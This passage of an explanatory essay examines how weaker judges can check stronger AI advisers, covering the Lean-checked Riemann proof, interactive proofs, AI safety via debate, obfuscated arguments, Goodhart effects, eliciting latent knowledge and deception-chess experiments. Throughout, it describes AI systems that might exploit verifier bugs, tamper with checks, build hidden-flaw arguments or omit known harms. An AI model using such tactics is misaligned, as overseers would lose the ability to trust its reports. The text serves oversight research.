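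An author could still cheat by adding the hypothesis itself as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked for this and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also published the running times of several independent checkers in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). One checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, or parallel streams of computation. Another, con-leche, needed 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, about three and a half hours of total computing time. A third, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files after Sutherland raised its step limit for five of them.

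The official kernel runs on a single thread and is much slower. It had accepted each file separately, but on 22 November Sutherland was still running it on the whole exported proof. The joint statement nevertheless lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, perhaps because someone else's run had finished.

The kernel itself can have bugs. AI systems became very good at finding them in 2026, and some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that he had not seen an AI do this without being told to, but that the bugs were real. He therefore supervised Claude as it wrote a proof checker called con-leche and a proof that con-leche never accepts a false theorem.

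Claude helped to write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, a program that checked it, which sounds circular. The official kernel also checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and that proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, adds that a compiler bug could still undermine con-leche. But different people wrote the other checkers, some in other programming languages. A false proof would have to get past all of them, through shared flaws or a different flaw in each. Sutherland has put the chance that something is wrong at about zero, which seems reasonable.

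The volunteers also took precautions against the code. A Lean file can run commands on the computer that opens it, so a hostile author could try to tamper with the test instead of passing it. Most of the independent checkers therefore worked from an exported copy of the proof that contains no commands. Someone checking an oracle's advice has the same problem, but a councillor has no equivalent way to remove whatever makes a speech persuasive.

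An oracle that answers only with formal proofs is probably the best example of a strong adviser with a weak judge. Its users don't need to believe it is honest or know how it works. They only have to agree on the question, accept the rules of logic and trust a small program that checks the proofs. They learn that a theorem is true without learning why, which may disappoint a mathematician but would be enough for a council that wants to know whether a dam will hold.

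The Riemann hypothesis was not guaranteed to have a proof short enough for a computer to check, and many claims that a plan is optimal probably have no such proof. The case shows how easy it can be to check a proof once it exists, but gives little evidence of how often an oracle could find one.

### Mathematics without a formal proof

A month earlier, in October 2026, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Fewer than half came with any Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena. Nobody can conclude much from this small number, because a paper without a formal proof has to wait for an expert with the time to read it. An adviser like this can easily write papers faster than experts can read them.

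Among the papers that come with code, Buzzard counted about 38 in which the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. Although OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily believe that a computer had confirmed the whole result.

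It can also be hard to agree on the statement. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes a line or two, but a recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic objects. The statement uses about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

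The judge's work is easy only when someone has already settled what the question means. Number theorists did this for the zeta function long ago. The council would need a similar definition of "best", and 10,000 lines might not be enough to state it.

### Questions the adviser cannot predict

A judge can sometimes check a claim without seeing the whole proof. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a judge with limited computing power asks a much stronger prover a series of random questions. The prover can always answer them if it is telling the truth, but will almost certainly contradict itself if it is lying.

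This kind of checking can work even for the claim that no alternative is better. Suppose the council can accept or reject each of 60 flood measures, and an oracle recommends one combination. Let g be a formula that equals 1 for every combination that beats the recommended one and 0 for every other. The oracle is right if the values of g over all 2⁶⁰ combinations sum to 0, but there are far too many for the council to add up itself.

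With only two measures, drains (x) and pumps (y), we can follow the method by hand. Each variable is 1 if the council includes that measure and 0 if not. Suppose only a plan with both would beat the oracle's plan, so g(x, y) = xy. The true total is then 1, but a dishonest oracle says it is 0. The judge and the oracle do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by the prime number 101.

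The judge first asks for the total with x left open. The true answer is

$$g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x$$

The oracle can't give this answer, because the judge would put in x = 0 and x = 1, add the results and get 1. It has to give a false formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, such as the constant 0. The judge then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of x. The oracle now has to defend the claim that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) is 0, when the sum is really 37.

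Next the judge asks for g(37, y) with y left open. The true answer is 37y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 37, so the oracle has to lie again and offers the formula 0. The judge picks another random number, say 58, and calculates g(37, 58) directly. 37 × 58 is 2,146, which leaves a remainder of 25, but the oracle's formula gives 0, so the judge knows the oracle lied.

The oracle can escape detection only if the judge picks a number at which the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 in each round, or about 2 per cent over both. With 60 measures there are 60 rounds, and a prime with about eighteen digits makes the chance negligible, as long as g is a reasonably simple polynomial. The judge evaluates g only once, but an honest oracle may have to do a vast amount of arithmetic to answer.

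The method comes from work by Carsten Lund and colleagues. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to show that interactive proofs can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes planning when the council can see only part of the river's state. A judge can therefore check many claims that probably have no short certificate.

But the judge has to put numbers such as 37 into g, even though no town can include its drains 37 times. This is harmless when g is a formula, but it makes no sense when the only way to compare plans is to ask a person, because nobody has an opinion about a plan that includes the drains 37 times. An adviser on flood policy would need a method that works when the judge can only compare real plans.

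### Letting two advisers argue

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for a weaker judge to check a stronger adviser. Two AI systems take turns making short statements to a human judge, who then decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that, in a well-designed debate, lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

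Suppose the first debater tells the council that the wall is the best plan. Its opponent has to name a better one. The first debater can reply with one objection to the opponent's plan, about either its cost or its side effects, and the judge then chooses between the two plans. The table gives the judge's choice in each case.

| Rival plan | After an objection about cost | After an objection about side effects |
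|---|---|---|
| Embankment | Rival | Wall |
| Paying farmers upstream | Wall | Rival |
| Moving the houses | Rival | Wall |

The first debater has a winning reply to whichever rival the opponent names. For example, it should answer the embankment by bringing up side effects. The wall will therefore win if both debaters play well, even though the judge hears about only one rival and one objection. If a single entry were changed so that paying the farmers was still better after an objection about cost, the opponent could win by naming that plan, because neither objection would defeat it. The result depends on all six entries, but the judge has to work out only one.

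If J(r, a) is 1 when the judge prefers the wall to rival r after objection a, and 0 otherwise, the first debater can always win exactly when

$$\forall r\ \exists a:\ J(r,a) = 1$$

The judge doesn't have to check the "for all" by searching for a better plan, because the opponent loses unless it finds one.

Real objections can be misleading, so the opponent may need a turn to answer, and the first debater may then need a turn to reply. A debate with ten turns and 1,000 possible statements at each could go 10³⁰ ways, but the judge follows only one. Similarly, a chess beginner who can't tell whether a position is winning could have two grandmasters play it out and see who gets checkmated.

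Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with optimal play, a debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time answer any question in PSPACE. If a single adviser gives an answer with supporting evidence, the same judge can answer only questions in NP. If plans are easy to compare, these include whether a better plan exists, but probably not whether the recommended plan is the best.

Optimal play is a very strong assumption. In the second version of the table, the opponent wins only if it proposes paying the farmers. If it doesn't, the judge will accept the wall, and nothing in the debate will reveal the mistake. So with real debaters, a win for the wall shows that the opponent could not find a plan the judge would prefer. That is still better evidence than an oracle's own report that the wall was the best of the 40,000 plans it tried, because the opponent had a strong incentive to look for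 a better one. The evidence is weaker if the debaters are copies of one model, because they are likely to overlook the same plans.

### Debates that real systems could carry out

Another problem with the 2018 result is that, to be sure of winning, an honest debater may need to follow an exponential number of possible debates to the end, which no machine could do. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras tried to remove this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023).

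They assume that someone could work out the answer step by step, following an agreed procedure that sometimes calls for a human judgement. To assess the wall, for example, the procedure might go through every street and ask a person whether its residents would be better off. Suppose the procedure has a million steps. People could carry out any one step but not all of them.

A simplified version of the idea works like a search for a mistake in a long sum. The first debater carries out a procedure of a million steps and states the result. If its opponent disagrees, the first debater also states the running result after 500,000 steps. If the opponent says that figure is already wrong, they look for the mistake in the first half, and otherwise they look in the second. They then divide that half in the same way, and so on. Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, about 20 rounds narrow the dispute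 to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

An honest debater can do this with little more work than the procedure itself takes, even if its opponent has exponentially more computing power. The debate is also efficient for the judge, who does very little. When people's judgements are predictable, the number of judgements the judge has to supply does not grow with the length of the procedure.

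However, a person may answer the same question differently on different days, so the debaters have to estimate how likely each answer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method can handle this if small errors in those estimates have only a limited effect on the final result. Suppose an error of size δ in every estimate can change the final probability by at most Kδ. To keep the final error to 5 percentage points, each estimate must be accurate to within 5/K points. The error of an estimate from n samples shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of samples needed grows as K². If 100 answers are enough when K is 1, 10,000 are needed when K is 10.

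The main limitation is that the advice has to come from a procedure, and much expert advice does not. An experienced engineer may feel sure that a riverbank is unsafe before she can say why, and a neural network may reach a correct forecast in a way that nobody can divide into steps. The debaters would then have to break the claim into smaller claims as they go along. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

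*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, deals with this by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true, without having to find a false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

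Suppose the prover's argument for the wall rests on 100 smaller claims. The estimator is fairly sure that one of them is false but has no idea which. In an ordinary debate, it would have to pick one and would usually be wrong. Here it can give each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the prover can't tell which claim is false either, it can't show that any of these figures is too low. The estimator can therefore express a justified doubt about the whole argument without identifying the false claim.

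The guarantee is that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent uses, provided the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true is unstable. If the claims are independent and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An argument that averages 100 estimates of flood damage is stable, because an error of 1 per cent in each estimate changes the average by at most 1 per cent.

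The Riemann proof would fail this test badly, since a single false step among millions could ruin it. That does no harm in Lean, where a kernel checks every step. But an honest adviser in this kind of debate has to find an argument that can survive some small mistakes, and a correct conclusion may not have one. The theorem doesn't show how many practical questions have such an argument. It also describes how debaters could play, and training might not produce debaters that play that way.

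### A human judgement as the last step

In the claim "The wall is the best thing to do", the word "best" has no definition like Mathlib's. Nobody had to ask what a zero of the zeta function was in November 2026, but two councillors can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the wall is best. A kernel can't help them, because it can only check claims whose terms are already defined.

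Supporters of debate reply that the judge doesn't need a definition. In their 2018 paper, Irving, Christiano and Amodei use the example of a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller only has to decide whether she still prefers Bali once she knows about the passport, and she can do that without a theory of what makes a holiday good.

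This is a good answer for many decisions. The council doesn't have to write down the value of the riverside before it asks for advice. If the first debater recommends the concrete pipe and leaves the riverside out of its drawings, its opponent can win by pointing out the omission. A single oracle that searches for whatever the councillors will approve has no opponent to do this. Debate therefore offers some protection when the stated values leave something out, as long as the opponent notices and the councillors care once they are told.

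Even a perfect debate may not find the best plan. In the formula above, J stands for what the judge would decide, so the debate finds the plan that this judge would prefer to every rival after hearing the best arguments on each side. If the judge doesn't care about the next village, an opponent gains nothing by pointing out that the plan will flood it.

Different judges can also reach different verdicts on the same debate. Suppose the last question is whether forty households should have to move in order to save the town a million pounds. Ann says yes and another councillor says no. Both understand the arguments, and more debate may not bring them to agree. The council could vote, as it does now, and it would at least be voting on a narrow question that everyone understands instead of a plan with thousands of parts.

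## The view that checking fails for advice about what to do

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that examples from the class NP give very little support to Christiano's claim that judging work is usually easier than producing it, because computer scientists only put a problem in NP if its answers are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and finishes, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

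Wentworth's example doesn't show that advice is hard to check. A programmer who wants to convince other people can write a program that obviously stops, and a council can refuse any plan it can't understand, though it will then miss good plans that are too complicated for it. But anyone who thinks people can check an oracle's advice needs to explain why advice would be easy to check, and critics have given several reasons to think it isn't.

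### A search for whatever looks best

Suppose an oracle can show the council a detailed picture of the town's future under any plan, and the councillors choose the future they like best. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong argued that a hostile oracle would design a future that looks irresistible but hides something terrible where nobody will look. He called this a siren world. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the oracle would have plenty of room to hide things.

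Armstrong then pointed out that the problem doesn't require a hostile oracle. If siren worlds are possible, an honest search through every possible future will also find them and rank them highly. Even futures that conceal nothing bad will reach the top of the list because they look impressive to inspectors. People in a happy town don't spend all day telling visitors how happy they are, so a town where people did might score higher.

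The same thing happens on a small scale whenever someone picks the best-looking of several options, and decision analysts call it the optimiser's curse. Suppose that every plan has a true value of 0, and that the council's judgement of each plan has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each judgement is right on average. But the plan with the highest score is the one with the luckiest error, and with n plans the expected size of that error is

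$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below x. This is a special case of a formula that Cook (2022) gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. It comes to about 1.5 for 10 plans, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. An honest oracle that searched a million equally good plans would therefore recommend one that looked almost five standard deviations better than it was.

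The problem shrinks when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original paper on the curse, simulated a choice between three options with evenly spaced true values. When the true values are equal, the chooser overrates the chosen option by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a gap of 1 between neighbours, this falls to 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 3, it falls to 0.07, and the chooser picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

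### When more search stops helping

A council can be disappointed by a plan and still have chosen well. Let the true value T of the plans vary too, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the council see only the score S = T + E, where E is its error. If both are normal, independent and equally spread out, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S] = S/2$$

so half of a high score is quality and half is luck. The best-looking of 10 plans scores about 2.2 and is worth 1.1. The best-looking of a million scores 6.9 and is worth 3.4. It is more overrated, but it is also much better, so the council was right to keep searching. It can avoid the disappointment by halving every score.

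The council should discount a score more when it is less sure of it, and this can change its choice. A plan with score S and an error of standard deviation σ has an expected value of S/(1 + σ²). Suppose the wall scores 2 with σ = 0.5, and an untested floating barrier scores 3 with σ = 2. The wall's expected value is then 1.6 and the barrier's is 0.6. So the council should be most sceptical of unusual plans, which a powerful search tends to find.

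All this assumes normally distributed errors, which are almost never enormous, but real people sometimes misunderstand a plan completely. Suppose the council does this with one plan in 10,000, overrating it by 100 to 1,000 points. The table gives the average true value of the plan the council chooses.

| Plans compared | Normal errors only | With rare misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
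| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

With 10,000 plans, there is a 63 per cent chance that the list includes at least one misread plan, and a misread plan will then win. With a million plans, about a hundred are misread. The winner is usually the plan the council misreads most badly, so it is barely better than one picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for errors with no upper limit. The result assumes that errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and that true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the score needed for acceptance rises, the expected true value of an accepted plan then eventually falls back to the average of all plans. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being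 a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when errors follow a power law, the score can even become negatively correlated with what people want, so that raising it makes things worse.

A judge's errors probably depend on the quality of the plan, since a bad plan has more flaws for the judge to miss. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent and found that the kind of effect stayed the same when both are light-tailed. They also gave an example with heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimisation does harm. So whether a council should want its oracle to search a million plans depends on how often people make huge mistakes, which is hard to measure because such mistakes are rare.

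Armstrong's own remedy was to search less. The council could take the first plan that seems good enough, or let the oracle choose only among combinations of ordinary decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 33.6 million combinations, but he thought these were unlikely to include a future that excels at impressing an inspector, because nobody designed them to do that. One critic objected that lowering the standard doesn't improve a plan in ways the standard leaves out. That is true, but a lower standard still makes the council less likely to choose the plan that fools it most.

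The council could also have a second panel judge the winning plan afresh. If the second panel also misjudges one plan in 10,000, it will catch almost all of the plans that fooled the first, provided the two panels make their mistakes independently and the oracle isn't looking for plans that please both. Two panels from the same town, reading the same report, may well make the same mistakes.

### A flaw that neither side can find

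Debate seems to offer a better remedy, because the opponent has a reason to look for the judge's mistakes and point them out. But the opponent might know that there is a mistake without being able to find it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string would move. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

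Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X except itself. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. If it could always tell, it could find the factors by repeating the process with smaller and smaller ranges.

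The honest debater could find the mistake in the last section's long sum by working out each running total to see which half was wrong, but here it has to guess which half. After ten rounds of splitting an argument in half, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having guessed right every time. Checking steps at random isn't much better. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, the judge has to check 500 of them for an even chance of finding it.

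Barnes and Christiano didn't think the example with primes would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments worried them more. A dishonest debater can pick a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if its answer is wrong, argue for the claim, and repeat. If its answer is wrong, after twenty claims it can expect to have about ten false ones to build on, all of which sounded reasonable when they came up. Honest arguments about the same problems were also long, and in one of them, the step the two sides disagreed about most was one that they considered roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent likely to be true. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

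This is a problem for honest advisers as well as dishonest ones. An honest adviser with a long argument can't prove that it contains no hidden mistake, so a careful judge has to either reject it or accept obfuscated arguments too. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident about many more questions than they could settle with an argument that a layperson can check step by step. An engineer who has inspected 300 riverbanks may be right about the next one without being able to give such an argument.

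### How far newer rules for debate help

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which lets the opponent put a probability on each smaller claim instead of finding the false one. It protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, on average over many questions, even when the argument is unstable. However, the judge will also reject some true conclusions that have no stable argument. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

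In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if making each smaller claim wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A low ρ is good. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use the same measure with simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The opponent can either dispute one of the smaller claims or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses.

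Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 published studies show that walls like the council's are effective. If the majority is in fact against the wall, at most 49 studies support it, so the prover must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one at random has about a 26 per cent chance of finding a false claim, and ten tries will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If the prover had claimed that only 50 studies support the wall, a single false claim would reverse the majority. The opponent might then have to check all 50, so it can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

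With two-thirds of the studies in favour, ρ is about 4. In a debate d levels deep, the opponent needs on the order of ρᵈ attempts to catch a lie. With five levels, that is 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts, while the full argument contains 99⁵, or nearly ten billion, claims. Under these rules, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and assumes nothing about how they will answer.

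"The wall is the best plan" is a poor subject for this kind of debate. Suppose the prover splits it into 40,000 claims that the wall is better than a rival plan, one for each rival. If just one claim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each claim has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being false, but the conclusion is certain to be false. So ρ is 40,000, and an honest prover would lose even if the wall is best. An opponent that knows of a better plan can still name it in an ordinary debate. The new rules help more with a claim such as "the wall will save more than it costs", which can be supported by many separate pieces of evidence.

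Barnes admired the theory but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because her question had always been how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She said a judge can already stay safe by ignoring both. Irving agreed that the practical question was still open. The summary shows that enough independent evidence can provide a stable argument, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Three flood models, for example, might all use the same rainfall data.

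Irving also explained in the comments that the estimator must know what the prover knows, for instance because the two are copies of the same model. A stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Another commenter asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable, since the prover writes the claims and could word them to exploit this. Irving replied that this could make even a complete human evaluation of the argument unsafe, and called it a big issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out the conditions under which debate would make an AI system safe, has to assume both stable arguments and good human input.

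Nobody has yet shown that training produces debaters who play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and the way language models learn in training, and they don't think the small size of their models fully explains the failure. They also don't think the result refutes the theory. They never tested arguments with hidden flaws, so the evidence that these rules prevent obfuscation is still almost entirely mathematical.

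### Plans that work in unfamiliar ways

A debate about a plan also assumes that the judge can understand how the plan works. Yudkowsky imagined asking someone in the tenth century how people a thousand years later might cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They wouldn't suggest an air conditioner, and even with a complete blueprint, they wouldn't expect it to cool anything, because it depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that they don't know. Yudkowsky called a system cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A council therefore can't conclude that a plan won't hurt the town just because its members can't imagine how it could.

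The obvious reply is that someone from the tenth century could sit in the room and feel it get colder. People use many things they don't understand after seeing them work. An adviser could also teach the underlying ideas, starting by showing that air gets hot when it is squeezed. Both replies work when the effects are quick and local, but a test only finds the effects people look for. From the 1930s, refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike many of the chemicals they replaced. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed any test in a kitchen, and chemists did not warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer.

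Nobody was hiding anything in that case, so the argument applies even to an honest adviser, which may not know about the harm either. A hostile adviser could deliberately choose methods that the judge does not know how to test.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised version of a conversation with Wentworth, takes the worry further. It describes a hypothetical list of every plan that would cure cancer. Many of the plans involve gaining a lot of power and resources, and most ways of doing that are bad for people. A researcher who read the plans and threw away the bad ones could still approve mostly bad plans, even if she rarely made mistakes. Suppose that only one working plan in 1,000 is acceptable, and that she recognises every good plan and 99 per cent of the bad ones. About ten bad plans would pass for each good one, so only about 9 per cent of the plans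 she approved would be acceptable.

One commenter replied that the same argument would apply to winning a game of chess against a grandmaster. The most reliable plan might be to drug the grandmaster, but chess programs search only over moves, so they suggest good moves. Another commenter guessed that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how closely it is connected to the real world. On that view, choosing pumps from a catalogue is fairly safe, but redesigning the economy is not. An oracle also doesn't have to draw plans at random. If half of its plans are acceptable, the same researcher's approval is right 99 per cent of the time. The argument is therefore much stronger against an unrestricted search than against an adviser that starts from what people already do.

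### Harms that the adviser leaves out

The adviser may know about a harm that the judge can't see. Barnes and Christiano thought it essential that a system that recommends a plan because of its consequences also tell people what those consequences are. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting a system to do this "eliciting latent knowledge".

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond, guarded by an AI system that predicts what the owners will see on the vault's camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the system might know that this had happened. The owners would like to train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward correct answers only when they can tell what is correct, and in those cases the system earns full reward whether it reports what it believes or what a person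 watching the footage would believe. These two methods give different answers only when people are fooled, and people can't produce training examples for those cases.

A council might train its oracle on thousands of past flood schemes whose results are well known. The oracle then recommends a wall, although its model of the ground predicts that the foundations will push water into cellars in the next parish in about eight years. When asked whether the wall will cause any problems, it says no. It has no hostile intent, but it has learned to give the answer people would give, and a councillor who read the engineers' report would say no.

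An adviser that honestly reported what it knew would mention the cellars, so this argument works only if the adviser is dishonest in effect, though it need not have bad intentions. Even an honest adviser might foresee ten thousand consequences, and it would need to know something about the council's values to decide which ones the council would want to hear about. Omission is also a practical problem with human advisers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments where one person argued for an answer, judges made many of their mistakes because that person had obscured the relevant evidence.

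A second copy of the oracle could have a reason to reveal the cellars, since that might win a debate. This is probably the best reply, and it explains why Irving wants both sides to know the same things. But debate doesn't work if both copies have learned to report what a person would believe, or if the evidence is a pattern in thousands of readings that neither copy can explain to the council. Bengio's plan for the same problem is to label statements in the training data by who made them, so that people could ask what is true instead of what someone would say.

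### Decisions that people can't learn from

In most skilled work, people find out which advisers are good by seeing how their advice turns out. A council that builds a wall against a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year will probably wait a long time to learn whether the wall was high enough, because the chance of such a flood in the first ten years is less than 10 per cent. And if the wall holds, the council still won't know what would have happened if it had moved the forty houses instead.

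Even when results are clear, it takes a long time to collect enough of them to judge an adviser. Suppose one adviser's advice turns out well 60 per cent of the time and another's half the time. A council would need the results of about 150 decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of recognising the better adviser and only a 5 per cent chance of mistaking the other for the better one. If it makes one major decision about the river every ten years, that will take about 1,500 years.

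Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considered in 2025 which kinds of research people could safely hand over to AI systems. Work is easiest to evaluate when its results can be measured, as with a program's speed. Ordinary experimental science is harder to evaluate, but other scientists can repeat the experiments and argue about them. Conceptual work is the hardest because it often deals with questions that experiments can't settle and experts still disagree about. "What is the best thing to do about the river?" includes all three. The council can measure the cost of the wall and test the concrete, but it can't find out by experiment how much the forty households' wishes should count.

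Carlsmith doesn't conclude that conceptual work is hopeless. People can examine a system's answers, how it reaches them and how it was trained, and progress on easier kinds of research could make these checks more reliable. There are also ways to get more feedback. A hundred towns that pool their results will learn in fifteen years what one would learn in 1,500. Researchers can give the oracle records of old decisions without the outcomes and compare its forecasts with what happened, as long as it hasn't already read about those outcomes. They can also test small grants and new bus routes in randomised trials.

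These methods test forecasts much better than they test values. They also work best for decisions that come up often, so they help less with a new world economy. These problems arise even with an honest adviser, which can't see the results early or find out what would have happened otherwise. A hostile adviser could exploit the delay by recommending plans that go well for as long as anyone is likely to keep records.

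## Experiments on whether people can check a stronger adviser

Chess is good for testing advice because a weak player can get help from a much stronger one, and a computer can work out afterwards which suggestions were good. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving a player an oracle far better at chess than either the player or the opponent. The oracle's advice would be meant to make the player either win or lose. The player would know the odds of having each kind of oracle, but not which kind they had. Hostile oracles would be common enough that following every suggestion would be worse than ignoring them all.

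Suppose a player wins half her games when she plays alone, 95 per cent when she follows a friendly oracle and 5 per cent when she follows a hostile one. If 30 per cent of oracles are friendly and she always follows the advice, she wins 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 5 = 32 per cent of her games. She does better if she ignores oracles she recognises as hostile. But even if she never mistakes a friendly oracle for a hostile one, she has to recognise about 57 per cent of the hostile ones to win as often as she would alone.

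Miller and his co-authors wanted to know how likely the oracle must be to be friendly before a player should listen to it. A threshold of 40 per cent, below which players did best to ignore the oracle, would be worse news than one of 20 per cent. To see whether the advice made a difference, they suggested that the player choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed.

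They expected that either kind of oracle would need to understand both people and chess. A hostile oracle has to find moves that look good but fail several turns later. A friendly one may have to avoid strong moves that look strange, and it can't prove its good intentions by announcing them, because a hostile oracle could say the same thing. Their paper is a proposal and reports no games.

Users of the online forum LessWrong tried a simpler version with human advisers. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a player called Alex took advice from one honest player and two liars, without knowing who was who. Alex's rating was very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers' ratings were about 1,500 to 1,600, and the organiser put the computer opponent at 1,200 to 1,300. These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. Someone rated d points below an opponent has an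 expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 400 points this is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so Alex was unlikely to win alone.

Alex won, but ended the game 70 per cent sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser. Alex had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move led to a better position than to think of a good move. This fits Christiano's claim that judging is easier than producing. But the liars had given mostly good advice early to gain trust, and the computer played so badly that the more trusted liar never got a real chance to betray Alex.

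The honest adviser also made mistakes. He once recommended a queen move that could have lost the queen. A liar talked Alex out of it by warning of a trap. The liar thought he had made the trap up, but it was real. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a position that was easy to win, and the others rejected the idea because it looked suspicious. The organiser arranged only two games, so we can learn little from them about how often a weak player can succeed.

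### Judges who can't see the evidence

Researchers have run much larger experiments with reading questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The AI debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each debater defended one answer for three rounds and could quote the story. Software marked each quotation that matched the text.

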